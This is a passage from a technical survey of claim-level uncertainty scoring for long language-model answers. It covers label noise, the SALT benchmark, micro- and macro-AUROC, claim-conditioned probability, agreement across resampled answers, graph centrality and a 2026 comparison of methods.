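Santilli and colleagues showed that answer length can make a scoring method look better than it is. They tested eight scoring methods on one-sentence answers from four small models, and labelled the answers in seven ways. Some scores fall as an answer gets longer because they multiply together the probabilities of its tokens, each below 1. Some labelling methods also penalize length because they measure how many words the answer shares with a short reference. A long correct answer then gets a low score and the label "wrong". Under such labels, counting tokens competed well with real scoring methods, but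 it came last when a language model judged the answers. On 450 answers that people had also labelled, the language-model judges agreed best with the humans.

A language-model judge's errors can correlate with the confidence scores being tested, especially if the same model also helps produce those scores, so Santilli and colleagues recommend first checking any judge against human labels. In experiments by Bouchard and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash used Wikipedia articles to grade its own answers and those of four other models. The best AUROC was 0.80 on the biographies Gemini wrote and 0.79 on Llama 4's, so there is no sign that grading its own answers had a large effect.

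FActScore's mistakes seem to correlate with CCP. In the five mistakes listed above, CCP gave low confidence to the two claims that FActScore wrongly rejected and high confidence to the three it wrongly accepted. The study selected those examples, but its totals also suggest a correlation. FActScore's error rates work out to roughly $a = 0.17$ and $b = 0.37$. If the mistakes were random, CCP's AUROC of 0.78 under human labels would drop to about 0.63 under FActScore labels. The study measured 0.74, and the other four scorers also lost less than the formula predicts. With only about 30 false claims in the hand-labelled sample, chance could explain part of the difference.

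A similar calculation applies to the web-search labels. If the annotator made random mistakes at the rates found in the planted-error test, even a perfect scorer would reach only about 0.82, whatever the share of false entities. Yet Obeso and colleagues report 0.87 and 0.90 for probes trained on such labels. Perhaps the annotator does better on real answers than on planted errors, or perhaps the probes learned to predict some of its mistakes.

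A tester can estimate $a$ and $b$ by hand-checking a sample, such as 200 claims labelled true and 200 labelled false, and then solve the formula for $A$ to correct the observed AUROC. The correction is valid only if the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the scores, so the tester should also compare the error rates of high-scoring and low-scoring claims within each label. Whoever checks the claims should not see the scores.

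### SALT: answers known in advance

Another way to avoid bad labels is to set tasks with only one correct answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, ICML, 2026) introduced a benchmark of such tasks called SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target). A program generates the problems and computes the answers, so it can produce new problems that no model saw in training. The main results cover six tasks.

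| Task | What the model must write | Atoms |
|---|---|---|
| DNA translation | the complement of each letter in a DNA sequence | 28,972 |
| Kronecker product | every entry of a large matrix built from two smaller ones | 8,618 |
| First-order logic | the truth value of every variable that follows from some formulas | 8,410 |
| Word collection | all the colours, say, in a passage, in order | 6,000 |
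| Code | the output of a Python function for a given input | 1,934 |
| Matrix multiplication | every entry of the product | 863 |

An atom is the smallest piece with its own meaning, such as one matrix entry, and a line is a group of atoms, such as a matrix row. The program extracts the final answer, splits it at commas or spaces, and compares each atom with the correct one in the same position. Only an exact match counts, so if the answer is 135, -135 is as wrong as 7. Amit and colleagues average over tasks so that the long DNA sequences don't dominate.

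The evaluation covered more than 50 models, from one with 0.5 billion parameters to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The scores came from token probabilities and the models' own statements of confidence. The benchmark also supports experiments on calibration and on how editing earlier parts of an answer affects what follows.

SALT's labels contain no noise, but they count an item as correct only if it is in the right place. If the correct list is "red blue red green" and the model writes "red red green", only the first word counts as correct, although all three words belong in the list. Aligning the two sequences before comparing them raised measured accuracy on every task, especially logic. Amit and colleagues kept the strict rule because a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix is still an error. The rule is harsh for a confidence score, because one omission can cause a run of well-founded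 atoms to be labelled false.

### Ranking across answers and within one answer

An AUROC also depends on which claims the test compares. Macro-AUROC is the usual AUROC with the claims from all answers pooled, so it may compare a true claim about one person with a false claim about another. Micro-AUROC compares only claims from the same answer:

$$\text{micro} = P(p_i > p_j \mid z_i = 1,\ z_j = 0,\ \text{same answer})$$

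Amit and colleagues credit the terms to *CLUE* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024). Elsewhere in machine learning, "micro" usually refers to pooling and "macro" to averaging over groups, so a paper's definitions are worth checking.

The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a model writes about a famous chemist and an obscure one, and a scorer gives every claim within each answer the same score.

| Answer | True claims | False claims | Score of every claim |
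|---|---|---|---|
| Famous chemist | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Obscure chemist | 1 | 9 | 0.3 |

The ten true and ten false claims make 100 true-false pairs. In 81 pairs, a true claim about the famous chemist scores higher than a false claim about the obscure one. One pair is in the wrong order. The other 18 pairs lie within a single answer and are ties, which count as half. The macro-AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, and the micro-AUROC is 0.5. The scores show which chemist the model is more accurate about, but they can't help someone reading one of the answers find its errors. Micro-AUROC is the better measure for that reader. It leaves out answers whose claims are all true or all false, because they contain no true-false pairs to compare.

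On SALT, the micro-AUROC for atoms clusters between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models, so the scores often do little better than guessing at locating errors within an answer. Amit and colleagues compared lines and atoms for the same models using macro-AUROC and found that the scores rank lines more accurately. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p \approx 7.5 \times 10^{-9}$), though it is small for the DNA task and much larger for word collection.

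### Why lines beat atoms when claims beat sentences

Bouchard and colleagues, by contrast, found the smaller unit easier to score, with claims having a higher AUROC than sentences in all ten comparisons. The results are compatible because sentences and SALT's lines combine different things.

A sentence often combines facts that the model generates with very different levels of confidence, so no single score can describe the whole sentence. Wang and colleagues call this mixing information entanglement. In their example, GPT-3.5 answered a question about Apple's founder several times. Every answer named the founders, but only one mentioned the sale of Ronald Wayne's stake. The names got an uncertainty of 0.004, and the sale got 7.965.

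A row of a matrix is more uniform because the model computes every entry in the same way. A hard problem therefore makes the whole row doubtful, and combining the row's tokens may average out some of the noise in their probabilities. Length may also help, because longer lines are more likely to contain an error, and SALT's best score for ranking, the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, tends to be lower for longer lines. Such a score can rank lines fairly well without identifying any of the wrong atoms.

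The scoring methods differ too. Bouchard and colleagues mostly used agreement between resampled answers, which SALT did not test. SALT's ranking of scoring methods only weakly matched their ranking on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Its low figures for atoms therefore suggest caution about using token probabilities and stated confidence on structured tasks, but they don't predict the AUROC of a resampling method on biographies.

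The AUROCs reported for prose may be higher than they would be if computed within each answer. Bouchard and colleagues report one AUROC for each model and dataset, which suggests that they pooled claims from different answers, as macro-AUROC does. The people in their biographies range from famous to obscure, so a scorer can raise its pooled AUROC by detecting which people are familiar to the model. For science and geography, they chose the topics with the longest Wikipedia articles. Those topics are probably more evenly familiar, and the best claim-level AUROC on them was lower than on biographies for all five models. Computing micro-AUROC on the same claims would show how much of the difference comes from pooling.

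## Scoring claims from token probabilities

A token-probability score combines the probabilities that the model computed while generating the words that express a claim, so it requires no second answer or outside evidence. But a probability can be low for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true.

### Claim probability, perplexity and entropy

Let $C$ be the positions in the answer that express the claim, and let $P(x_j \mid x_{<j})$ be the probability of the word $x_j$ given all the text before it. If a word consists of several tokens, its probability is the product of theirs. The simplest score is the claim probability:

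$$\prod_{j \in C} P(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

Because it is a product, this score penalizes length: ten words with a probability of 0.95 each give only 0.60.

Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the logarithms:

$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{j \in C} \log P(x_j \mid x_{<j})\Bigr)$$

Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of a claim's token probabilities, so a higher value means lower confidence. Like any average, it can hide one improbable word among several probable ones.

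Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all the words $x$ that it could have written at a position. The usual claim score is the highest entropy at any position:

$$\max_{j \in C} \Bigl(-\sum_x P(x \mid x_{<j}) \log P(x \mid x_{<j})\Bigr)$$

Fadeeva and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the maximum token entropy worked noticeably better than the average or the minimum. But entropy does not depend on which word the model wrote. If the model gives "chemist" a probability of 0.50 and "physicist" 0.10, the entropy is the same whichever of the two it writes.

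All three scores also treat a choice between synonyms as doubt about the fact.

### Why a true word can have a low probability

Suppose the model has written "Mara Ellison was a Canadian" and gives the next word these probabilities:

| Next word | Probability | Relation to "chemist" |
|---|---|---|
| chemist | 0.50 | the word the model wrote |
| biochemist | 0.20 | entails it |
| woman | 0.20 | neutral |
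| physicist | 0.10 | contradicts it |

The claim that Ellison was a chemist gets a raw probability of 0.50 at this word. The other half goes to alternatives that reflect different kinds of doubt. "Woman" reflects doubt about which fact to mention, because the sentence could have continued "woman who taught in Halifax" and named Ellison's profession later. "Biochemist" reflects mostly doubt about wording, since a biochemist is a kind of chemist. Only "physicist" reflects doubt about the fact itself.

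Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) keeps the doubt about the fact and removes the rest. It is the probability of what the word means, on the condition that the model was going to state this type of fact at all:

$$\text{CCP}(x_j) = P(\text{meaning} \mid \text{claim type},\ x_{<j})$$

By the definition of conditional probability, this equals

$$\frac{P(\text{meaning},\ \text{claim type} \mid x_{<j})}{P(\text{claim type} \mid x_{<j})}$$

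The derivation then assumes that each meaning belongs to only one claim type. "Chemist" always states a profession, for example, so the probability of "this meaning and this type" is just the probability of the meaning. Several words can share a meaning and several meanings can share a type, so both probabilities are sums over words. Let $M$ be the words that mean the same as $x_j$, and $T$ the words that state the same type of fact:

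$$\text{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{x \in M} P(x \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{x \in T} P(x \mid x_{<j})}$$

An entailment model decides which words belong in each set. The program takes the $K$ most probable words at the position, usually ten, and substitutes each one for the original word. The entailment model then compares the new version of the claim with the original, each cut off after that word. If the new version entails the original, the word belongs in both $M$ and $T$. If it contradicts the original, the word belongs only in $T$, because two statements can contradict each other only if they answer the same question. For example, "born in 1929" contradicts "born in 1931", but "born in Halifax" does not. The program leaves neutral words out of both sums.

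In the example, the numerator is 0.50 + 0.20 and the denominator adds 0.10 for "physicist":

$$\frac{0.70}{0.80} = 0.875$$

The direction of the entailment test matters. "Canadian biochemist" implies "Canadian chemist", but "Canadian scientist" does not, so the program would treat "scientist" as neutral and ignore it.

A claim's score is the product of the CCPs of its words. Function words such as "was" and "a" count as 1, so only the content words can change the score. If both words in the name "Mara Ellison" also have a CCP of 1, the claim that she was a chemist scores 0.875, which is the CCP of "chemist".

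The birth year works the same way. The model gave "1931" a probability of 0.45, "1929" 0.25 and "Halifax" 0.15. CCP drops "Halifax". If other years share 0.05, the score is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25 + 0.05) = 0.60, as in the first table of the Ellison example.

CCP can assign different scores to cases that the simpler methods score the same. In the table below, "chemist" always has a probability of 0.50 and the three alternatives have 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, in the order shown.

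| Alternatives to "chemist" | Raw probability | Entropy | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| physicist, botanist, geologist | 0.50 | 1.22 | 0.50 |
| biochemist, woman, physicist | 0.50 | 1.22 | 0.875 |
| woman, citizen, pioneer | 0.50 | 1.22 | 1.00 |

As the last row shows, CCP is 1 whenever no alternative contradicts the original, however improbable the chosen word was. CCP therefore overstates a claim's certainty when the entailment model mistakes contradictions for neutral pairs.

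### Results on biographies

Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP in 2024 on models that are now old. They asked each model for biographies of 100 people whom GPT-4 had listed as the most famous since 1900, and limited each answer to 256 tokens. The table gives AUROCs for the English biographies against FActScore labels. P(True) is the probability that the model answers "True" when asked whether its own claim is true.

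| Score | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 13B | Jais 13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Claim probability | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| P(True) | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

CCP has the highest AUROC for every model, by 0.04 to 0.07 over the next-best score. The margins of error are mostly 0.03 to 0.05, so the result for any single model is inconclusive, but chance is unlikely to explain a lead on every model. CCP also came first in Chinese, Arabic and Russian tests with human labels, though in Chinese it beat P(True) only by 0.64 to 0.63.

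An AUROC of 0.66 still means that a false claim outranks a true one in about a third of pairs. The area under the precision-recall curve for finding false claims was 0.34 for Mistral, where random scores would have reached about 0.29 because about 29% of claims were false. For Jais it was 0.33 against a base of about 0.16, a much larger gain.

The improvement over claim probability was smallest for OpenAI's models, at 0.04 for GPT-3.5 in English and 0.01 for GPT-4 in Arabic. At the time, OpenAI returned only five alternatives per token. That probably explains part of the weak GPT-3.5 result but not all, since cutting the alternatives from ten to five lowered performance by only 0.02 on another model. The GPT-4 figure is based on about 15 false claims among 200, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

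The scores also ranked claims less well as answers got longer. Fadeeva and colleagues suggest that models begin with easy, well-known facts and move on to harder ones.

CCP mainly reduces false alarms. For any word, it is at least as high as the raw probability, because the numerator includes the original word and the denominator can't exceed 1. It helps detect false claims only indirectly, because raising the scores of true claims allows a higher threshold, which catches more false claims without flagging as many true ones. In one biography of Madonna, claim probability flagged a correct claim, while CCP flagged the incorrect number of awards.

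### Which parts of the method matter

Fadeeva and colleagues changed one part of CCP at a time on Vicuna's English biographies. The standard version has an AUROC of 0.66.

| Version of CCP | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.66 |
| Geometric mean over words instead of product | 0.65 |
| Lowest word score only | 0.64 |
| Function words scored like other words | 0.63 |
| Five alternatives instead of ten | about 0.64 |
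| Entailment model sees only the two words | 0.64 |
| Entailment model sees the whole sentence up to the word | 0.59 |

All of these differences are within the margin of error except the one in the last row. A plausible explanation is that when two long passages differ in only one word, the entailment model attends to the shared text and labels too many pairs as entailment. The standard version avoids this by keeping only the earlier words that belong to the claim.

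Using more than about eight alternatives brought no further gain. The size of the entailment model also made little difference, since one with 22 million parameters did as well as one with 350 million.

The small model also keeps CCP fast. Generating 100 biographies with Mistral 7B and computing claim probabilities took 18.5 seconds on two graphics processors. Adding CCP raised the total to 19.1 seconds with the small entailment model and 20.1 with the large one, an overhead of 3% to 8%. These times exclude splitting the answer into claims and matching the claims to tokens, both of which the study did with a language model. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) estimate in *MUCH* that splitting an answer with a language model takes at least as much computation as writing it, so the overhead of the full procedure could be above 100%.

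### When the scores mislead

CCP is still a product, so claims with many content words tend to score low. Taking the geometric mean removes this effect but did slightly worse in the test above. Longer claims may be false more often, in which case penalizing length helps the ranking. But a reader who sees a score of 0.60 can't tell whether it comes from one doubtful date or ten nearly certain words.

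Cutting the list of alternatives can distort the values as well. Suppose the model gives the chosen birth year a probability of 0.10 and spreads the remaining 0.90 evenly over 45 other years. With ten alternatives, CCP counts only nine of the other years:

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 9 \times 0.02} \approx 0.36$$

The score would be 0.10 if all 46 years were included. Leaving years out may do little harm to the ranking, since most other scores rise too, but it makes 0.36 a poor estimate of the chance that the date is right. Fadeeva and colleagues did not test calibration.

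Training after pretraining is another source of error. During pretraining, a model learns to match how often each token follows a given text. Developers then tune it towards answers that people or automatic graders prefer, which can concentrate probability on one favoured answer even when the evidence for it is weak.

Token probabilities can differ greatly from the real odds, even for a coin flip or a die roll. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model to produce random outcomes. Both models gave "heads" a probability of almost 1 for a coin flip. For a die roll, GPT-4.1 gave "4" a probability of 0.96, which fell only to 0.92 when the prompt specified a fair die. They did not test the models before tuning, so tuning may not be the cause, and saying "heads" is not a factual error. But the test shows that a model can give a token a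 probability of almost 1 when there is no evidence for that outcome.

A false statement can also be probable because similar statements are common in that kind of text. The false claim about Stephen Hawking's early aptitude for science, which CCP scored at 0.82, may be an example. Biographies of scientists often mention early aptitude, so a model can assign the claim a high probability without any information about Hawking's childhood. Likely alternatives such as "talent" would express the same false claim, and CCP would add their probabilities to the numerator. The probabilities also depend on the text already written, so an earlier error can make a related later one look more certain.

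### CCP since 2024

Later studies have mostly kept CCP's definition and changed how they compute it or what they apply it to. In late 2025, Dentan and colleagues still described CCP as the state of the art.

One method splits answers without using a language model. It starts a new unit at each function word or punctuation mark, except where several come in a row, so "in 1931 in Halifax" becomes "in 1931" and "in Halifax". Every unit is already a run of tokens, so none is left without matching tokens, and splitting takes only 0.2% of the time needed to generate the answers. However, a unit such as "in 1931" makes sense only with the rest of the sentence. The method was tested on four small open models from 2024 and 2025, in English, French, Spanish and German.

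Dentan and colleagues conclude that current methods, including CCP, could still be much more accurate and faster. The answers in their benchmark averaged only 24.5 tokens, and they kept only those for which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed on every label. This filter removed many labelling errors, but probably also many of the harder claims.

Some implementations simplify the entailment test. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compares the ten most likely tokens without the surrounding claim. This is easy to compute from stored probabilities, but a token may be only part of a word, and removing the context lowered the AUROC slightly in the original tests. The program compares the alternatives with the token in the text if that token is among the ten. The token can be missing from the ten when the model scores an answer from an existing dataset, and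 the program then compares the alternatives with another token.

*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) applies CCP to text from reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and averages the claim scores into one score for the whole text. That score doesn't show which claims are doubtful.

Other methods weight tokens differently. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) describes Token-SAR, which gives more weight to tokens whose removal would change the answer's meaning more. Focus, a method from 2023, selects keywords, corrects their probabilities and carries uncertainty forward from earlier words. *HalluEntity* (2025) compares it with CCP for finding false names and other entities. Dentan and colleagues left Focus out of their benchmark because it needs attention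 scores, which fast modern software doesn't store. These scores record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones.

Some methods depart further from CCP by learning the score from examples. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes small modules trained to use attention patterns and token probabilities to predict whether a claim is false. These modules need labelled training data and access to the model's internals.

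### Which models expose token probabilities

For most of the leading commercial models, none of these scores is available. The table shows the position in late 2026.

| Provider | Without token probabilities | With token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with reasoning switched off; up to 20 alternatives |
| Anthropic | all Claude models | none |
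| Google | Gemini 3.X | Gemini 2.5 Flash, though users' reports conflict; up to 20 alternatives |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 and newer | older models; up to 8 alternatives |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", a setting that Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack. Even with this setting, it is worth testing how many alternative tokens a model returns. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who switched reasoning off could get the chosen token's probability from several GPT-5 models, but requests for two or more alternatives often failed. Claim probability and perplexity need only the chosen token's probability, but CCP and entropy need the alternatives.

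On Google's forum, a reply in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* describes the lack of token probabilities in the 3.X models as intended, but doesn't cover Gemini 4. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that token probabilities had stopped working even on Gemini 2.5.

Some interfaces ignore a request for token probabilities without returning an error. According to xAI's *Chat Completions*, the company's newer models do this. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers using Claude through OpenAI's software, also lists the request as ignored and the response field as always empty. A program that computes scores should therefore check that the probabilities have arrived, because the product of an empty list is 1, which would make every claim look certain.

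Twenty alternatives are enough for CCP, which improves little beyond eight, but they give only an approximate entropy. Toney-Wails and Wails, who received the top 20 from OpenAI and DeepSeek in 2025, treated the remaining probability as a single "other" token, which makes the entropy too low. For example, 20 tokens with probability 0.01 each contribute 0.92 to the entropy, but a single token with probability 0.20 contributes only 0.32. Interfaces also list alternatives one token at a time, while CCP compares whole words. Fadeeva and colleagues obtained whole words with beam search, which extends several candidate continuations in parallel and is easiest to run on an open-weight model.

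If a closed model doesn't provide token probabilities, its answer can be run through an open model and that model's probabilities used instead. Fadeeva and colleagues argue against testing scores this way, because the open model might have generated a quite different answer. A low probability would then reflect the open model's uncertainty, even though the closed model may have given the claim a high probability.

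Reasoning creates a separate difficulty, even when all of a model's token probabilities are available. A model may alternate between 1929 and 1931 in its reasoning, settle on 1931, and then copy that year into the answer with a probability near 1. The answer's probabilities would no longer reflect the earlier uncertainty, so a scorer would also need the probabilities from the reasoning.

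## Scoring claims by agreement across resampled answers

When a language model answers the same prompt several times, facts it learned in training will usually recur, while details it made up will often change. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) used this difference to score sentences written by GPT-3, comparing each sentence with 20 further answers to the same prompt.

Later methods apply the idea to individual claims. All sample with some randomness, because a model that always picks its most probable token would produce nearly the same answer every time. Each new answer also needs a fresh conversation, or the model could copy what it wrote before. The methods differ in how they compare a claim with the new answers.

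Suppose the model answers the question about Mara Ellison five more times:

1. Ellison, a chemist born in Halifax in 1929, taught for thirty years.
2. Mara Ellison was a chemist. She was born in Halifax in 1931 and won the Harrow Medal in 1978.
3. Mara Ellison was a chemist, born in Halifax in 1931.
4. Mara Ellison was a chemist who taught for thirty years and won the Harrow Medal in 1978.
5. Mara Ellison was a chemist. She was born in Halifax in 1934.

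Suppose the original reply also falsely claimed that Ellison wrote a textbook on dyes. The table shows how many of the five answers imply each claim, contradict it, or are neutral.

| Claim | Truth | Imply | Contradict | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellison was a chemist | true | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ellison was born in Halifax | true | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Ellison won the Harrow Medal in 1978 | true | 2 | 0 | 3 |
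| Ellison was born in 1931 | false | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ellison wrote a textbook on dyes | false | 0 | 0 | 5 |

### Claim-response entailment

The simplest method compares the claim with each new answer as a whole and averages the results. With $m$ new answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the score of claim $c$ is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \eta(y_j, c)$$

where $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1 from an entailment model. Let $p_e$ be the probability that the answer implies the claim and $p_c$ the probability that it contradicts it. There are three common choices for $\eta$:

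- Entailment uses $p_e$, so an omission counts against the claim as much as a contradiction does.
- Non-contradiction uses $1 - p_c$, so an omission counts in the claim's favour.
- Contrasted entailment uses $p_e/(p_e + p_c)$, which leaves out the neutral class.

The next table applies the three rules to the Ellison claims, assuming that the entailment model always gives the correct label a probability of 1 and that a neutral answer counts as 0.5 under the third rule.

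| Claim | Truth | Entailment | Non-contradiction | Contrasted entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | true | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Halifax | true | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Medal | true | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 1931 | false | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Textbook | false | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| AUROC | | 0.92 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Scoring by non-contradiction flags the false birth year, because other answers give other years. It doesn't flag the false claim that Ellison wrote a textbook, because no answer denies it. Scoring by entailment flags the textbook claim but can't distinguish the false birth year from the true claim about the medal, which three answers leave out.

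Contrasted entailment looks perfect here only because of the assumption about neutral answers. When an answer is neutral, $p_e$ and $p_c$ are both tiny, and $p_e/(p_e+p_c)$ can take almost any value between 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01 give 0.8, and swapping them gives 0.2. If the three answers that omit the medal each counted as 0.2, and the five that omit the textbook each counted as 0.8, the medal would score 0.52 and the textbook 0.80.

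Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced the contrasted rule for long answers in *LUQ*. They had found that older methods, which compare whole answers, rate almost any two long texts on the same subject as similar. LUQ therefore checks one sentence at a time, and a variant, LUQ-Atomic, checks atomic claims. They averaged these scores over all of a model's answers to a question and compared the average with the share of true claims. For biographies by six models, the correlation between uncertainty and factuality ranged from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and LUQ-Atomic did better than the sentence version. These whole-answer correlations don't show whether the scores identify the false claims within an answer.

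Bouchard and colleagues compared the three rules, and plain entailment ranked claims best for every model and dataset. Its AUROC was higher than that of contrasted entailment by at most about 0.04, and higher than that of non-contradiction by 0.03 to 0.09. Omissions therefore seem to be informative, probably because many invented details are like the textbook, in that other answers give different details that don't contradict them.

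A language model can replace the entailment model and judge, "yes" or "no", whether each new answer supports the claim. The score is then the share of "yes" verdicts. With five answers, the score can take only six values, so many claims tie, as the medal and the birth year do at 0.4.

### Matching claims with claims

Entailment models can struggle when one of the two texts is long. Matched-unit scoring avoids this by splitting the new answers as well. It compares the claim with each unit $s$ in an answer, keeps the best result, and averages over the answers:

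$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ \max_{s \in y_j}\ \eta(s, c)$$

LUQ-Pair, another variant from Zhang and colleagues, does this with sentences and also beat the original LUQ on whole answers.

Taking the best match can miss both support and contradiction. If a new answer is split into "Ellison won the Harrow Medal" and "Ellison received the medal in 1978", neither part alone implies the full medal claim, although together they do. With non-contradiction, an unrelated unit can hide a conflict. The first new answer says that Ellison taught for thirty years, which doesn't contradict a birth in 1931, so that unit scores near 1 and hides the contradiction with 1929. Since nearly every answer has some unrelated unit, nearly every claim scores close to 1. Bouchard and colleagues' sentence-level test is consistent with this explanation, since matched non-contradiction had an AUROC of about 0.5 on science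 and geography, the same as guessing.

They did not test the matched-claims method. With 25 claims per answer and ten new answers, it would have needed about 6,250 comparisons per prompt, compared with 250 for claim-response entailment.

### Graph centrality

Counting "yes" verdicts treats all new answers alike. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (2024), also use information about which claims appear together. Their method has four steps:

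1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A language model splits some or all of the answers into claims and merges the lists, leaving out claims that an earlier claim already covers.
3. The language model checks every claim against every answer. Where an answer supports a claim, the program draws a line between the two.
4. The program scores each claim by how central it is in the resulting network.

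The simplest measure of centrality, degree, is the number of lines that meet at a claim. This is the same as counting "yes" verdicts. Closeness centrality instead uses the number of steps from the claim to everything else in the network. In the version that Bouchard and colleagues use, with $m$ answers and $n$ distinct claims, it is

$$\frac{m + 2(n-1)}{\sum_{v \neq c} d(c, v)}$$

where $d(c, v)$ is the number of steps on the shortest path from claim $c$ to node $v$, which may be an answer or another claim. The numerator is the smallest total possible. A claim that every answer supports is one step from each answer and two steps from each other claim, so it scores 1.

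The five new answers about Ellison contain seven distinct claims: the first four in the table, the two other birth years, and the thirty years of teaching. The numerator is 5 + 2 × 6 = 17. The chemist claim scores 1, Halifax scores 17/19, or 0.89, the medal scores 17/27, or 0.63, and the 1931 birth scores 17/29, or 0.59. Closeness breaks the tie between the medal and the birth year, correctly ranking the medal higher.

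However, this is a rather weak reason to prefer the medal, which scores higher only because the fourth answer also mentions teaching. That puts one more claim within two steps of the medal. Without that mention, both claims would score 0.59. Closeness gives higher scores to claims that appear alongside many others. This helps if false claims tend to appear alongside unusual ones. Jiang and colleagues found this pattern in their networks, where false claims were generally further from other claims than true ones were.

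They compared closeness with plain counting on FActScore biographies and on PopQA, a set of questions on many subjects that they adapted to ask for a paragraph of facts. The table shows AUROCs with ten answers per question.

| Model | Biographies: counting | Biographies: closeness | PopQA: counting | PopQA: closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.852 | 0.898 | 0.789 | 0.809 |
| GPT-4 | 0.839 | 0.855 | 0.771 | 0.800 |
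| Llama 3 70B | 0.829 | 0.867 | 0.756 | 0.784 |

Closeness scored 0.02 to 0.05 higher than counting on the two main datasets. On a third, Natural Questions, the difference was only −0.001 to 0.011. Jiang and colleagues had less confidence in the labels there, because their automatic checker rejected more true claims. Other centrality measures did less well. Betweenness, the share of shortest paths that run through a claim, did worse than counting on both main datasets.

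### Turning a claim into a question

All these methods compare long answers, which may leave out the fact being checked. Asking a question such as "In what year was Mara Ellison born?" makes the model address that fact directly.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use questions in this way. They aim to detect confabulations, which they define as outputs that are both arbitrary and incorrect. The method splits a long answer into short factual statements and has a language model write questions that each statement would answer. The model under test then answers each question several times. A program groups answers with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the groups' shares. If five answers give Ellison's birth year as 1931, 1929, 1931, 1934 and 1931, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy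 is 0.95. It would be 0 if all five agreed and 1.61 if all differed.

The new answers can agree with one another and still contradict the claim. If the model answered "1929" all five times, the entropy would be 0 even though the claim says Ellison was born in 1931. The question-based scorers in Bouchard and colleagues' study have this weakness because they compare the new answers only with one another.

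Bakman and colleagues tested three ways to score a claim using uncertainty methods designed for short answers. The first pairs the claim with the user's original prompt. The second pairs it with a question written for that claim. The third has the model answer the written question and scores the new answer, but gives the claim the highest possible uncertainty if the new answer doesn't match it. In tests on 50 biography questions and 50 questions on other topics, the third generally worked best and the first worst. Averaging over five questions per claim nearly always helped, but the methods still ranked claims less well than they ranked short answers to trivia questions.

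### The 2026 comparison

Most of these studies tested a new method against a few older ones, but Bouchard and colleagues ran the main families of methods on the same answers. Five models each wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model then answered every prompt ten more times. The labels for the claims came from FActScore grading. For the question-based scorers, a language model wrote one question per claim, and the model under test answered it six times.

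The table shows the AUROC of the best scorer in each family.

| Model | Biographies: entailment | Biographies: graph | Biographies: questions | Science and geography: entailment | Science and geography: graph | Science and geography: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.654 | 0.671 | 0.673 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.755 | 0.759 | 0.644 | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.557 |
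| GPT-4o mini | 0.774 | 0.783 | 0.623 | 0.718 | 0.716 | 0.582 |
| GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.618 | 0.703 | 0.704 | 0.555 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.578 |

Claim-response entailment was the best method or within 0.01 of the best in all ten settings. The top scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.80, while question-based scoring ranged from 0.56 to 0.65.

The small lead of the graph methods is partly due to selection, because the graph column shows the best of five measures, chosen separately for each setting after the results were in. Someone building a system has to choose one measure in advance. Closeness was about equal to entailment or 0.01 better on biographies, and about 0.01 worse on science and geography. Closeness also requires splitting and merging the claims from all the new answers, so entailment is the better default.

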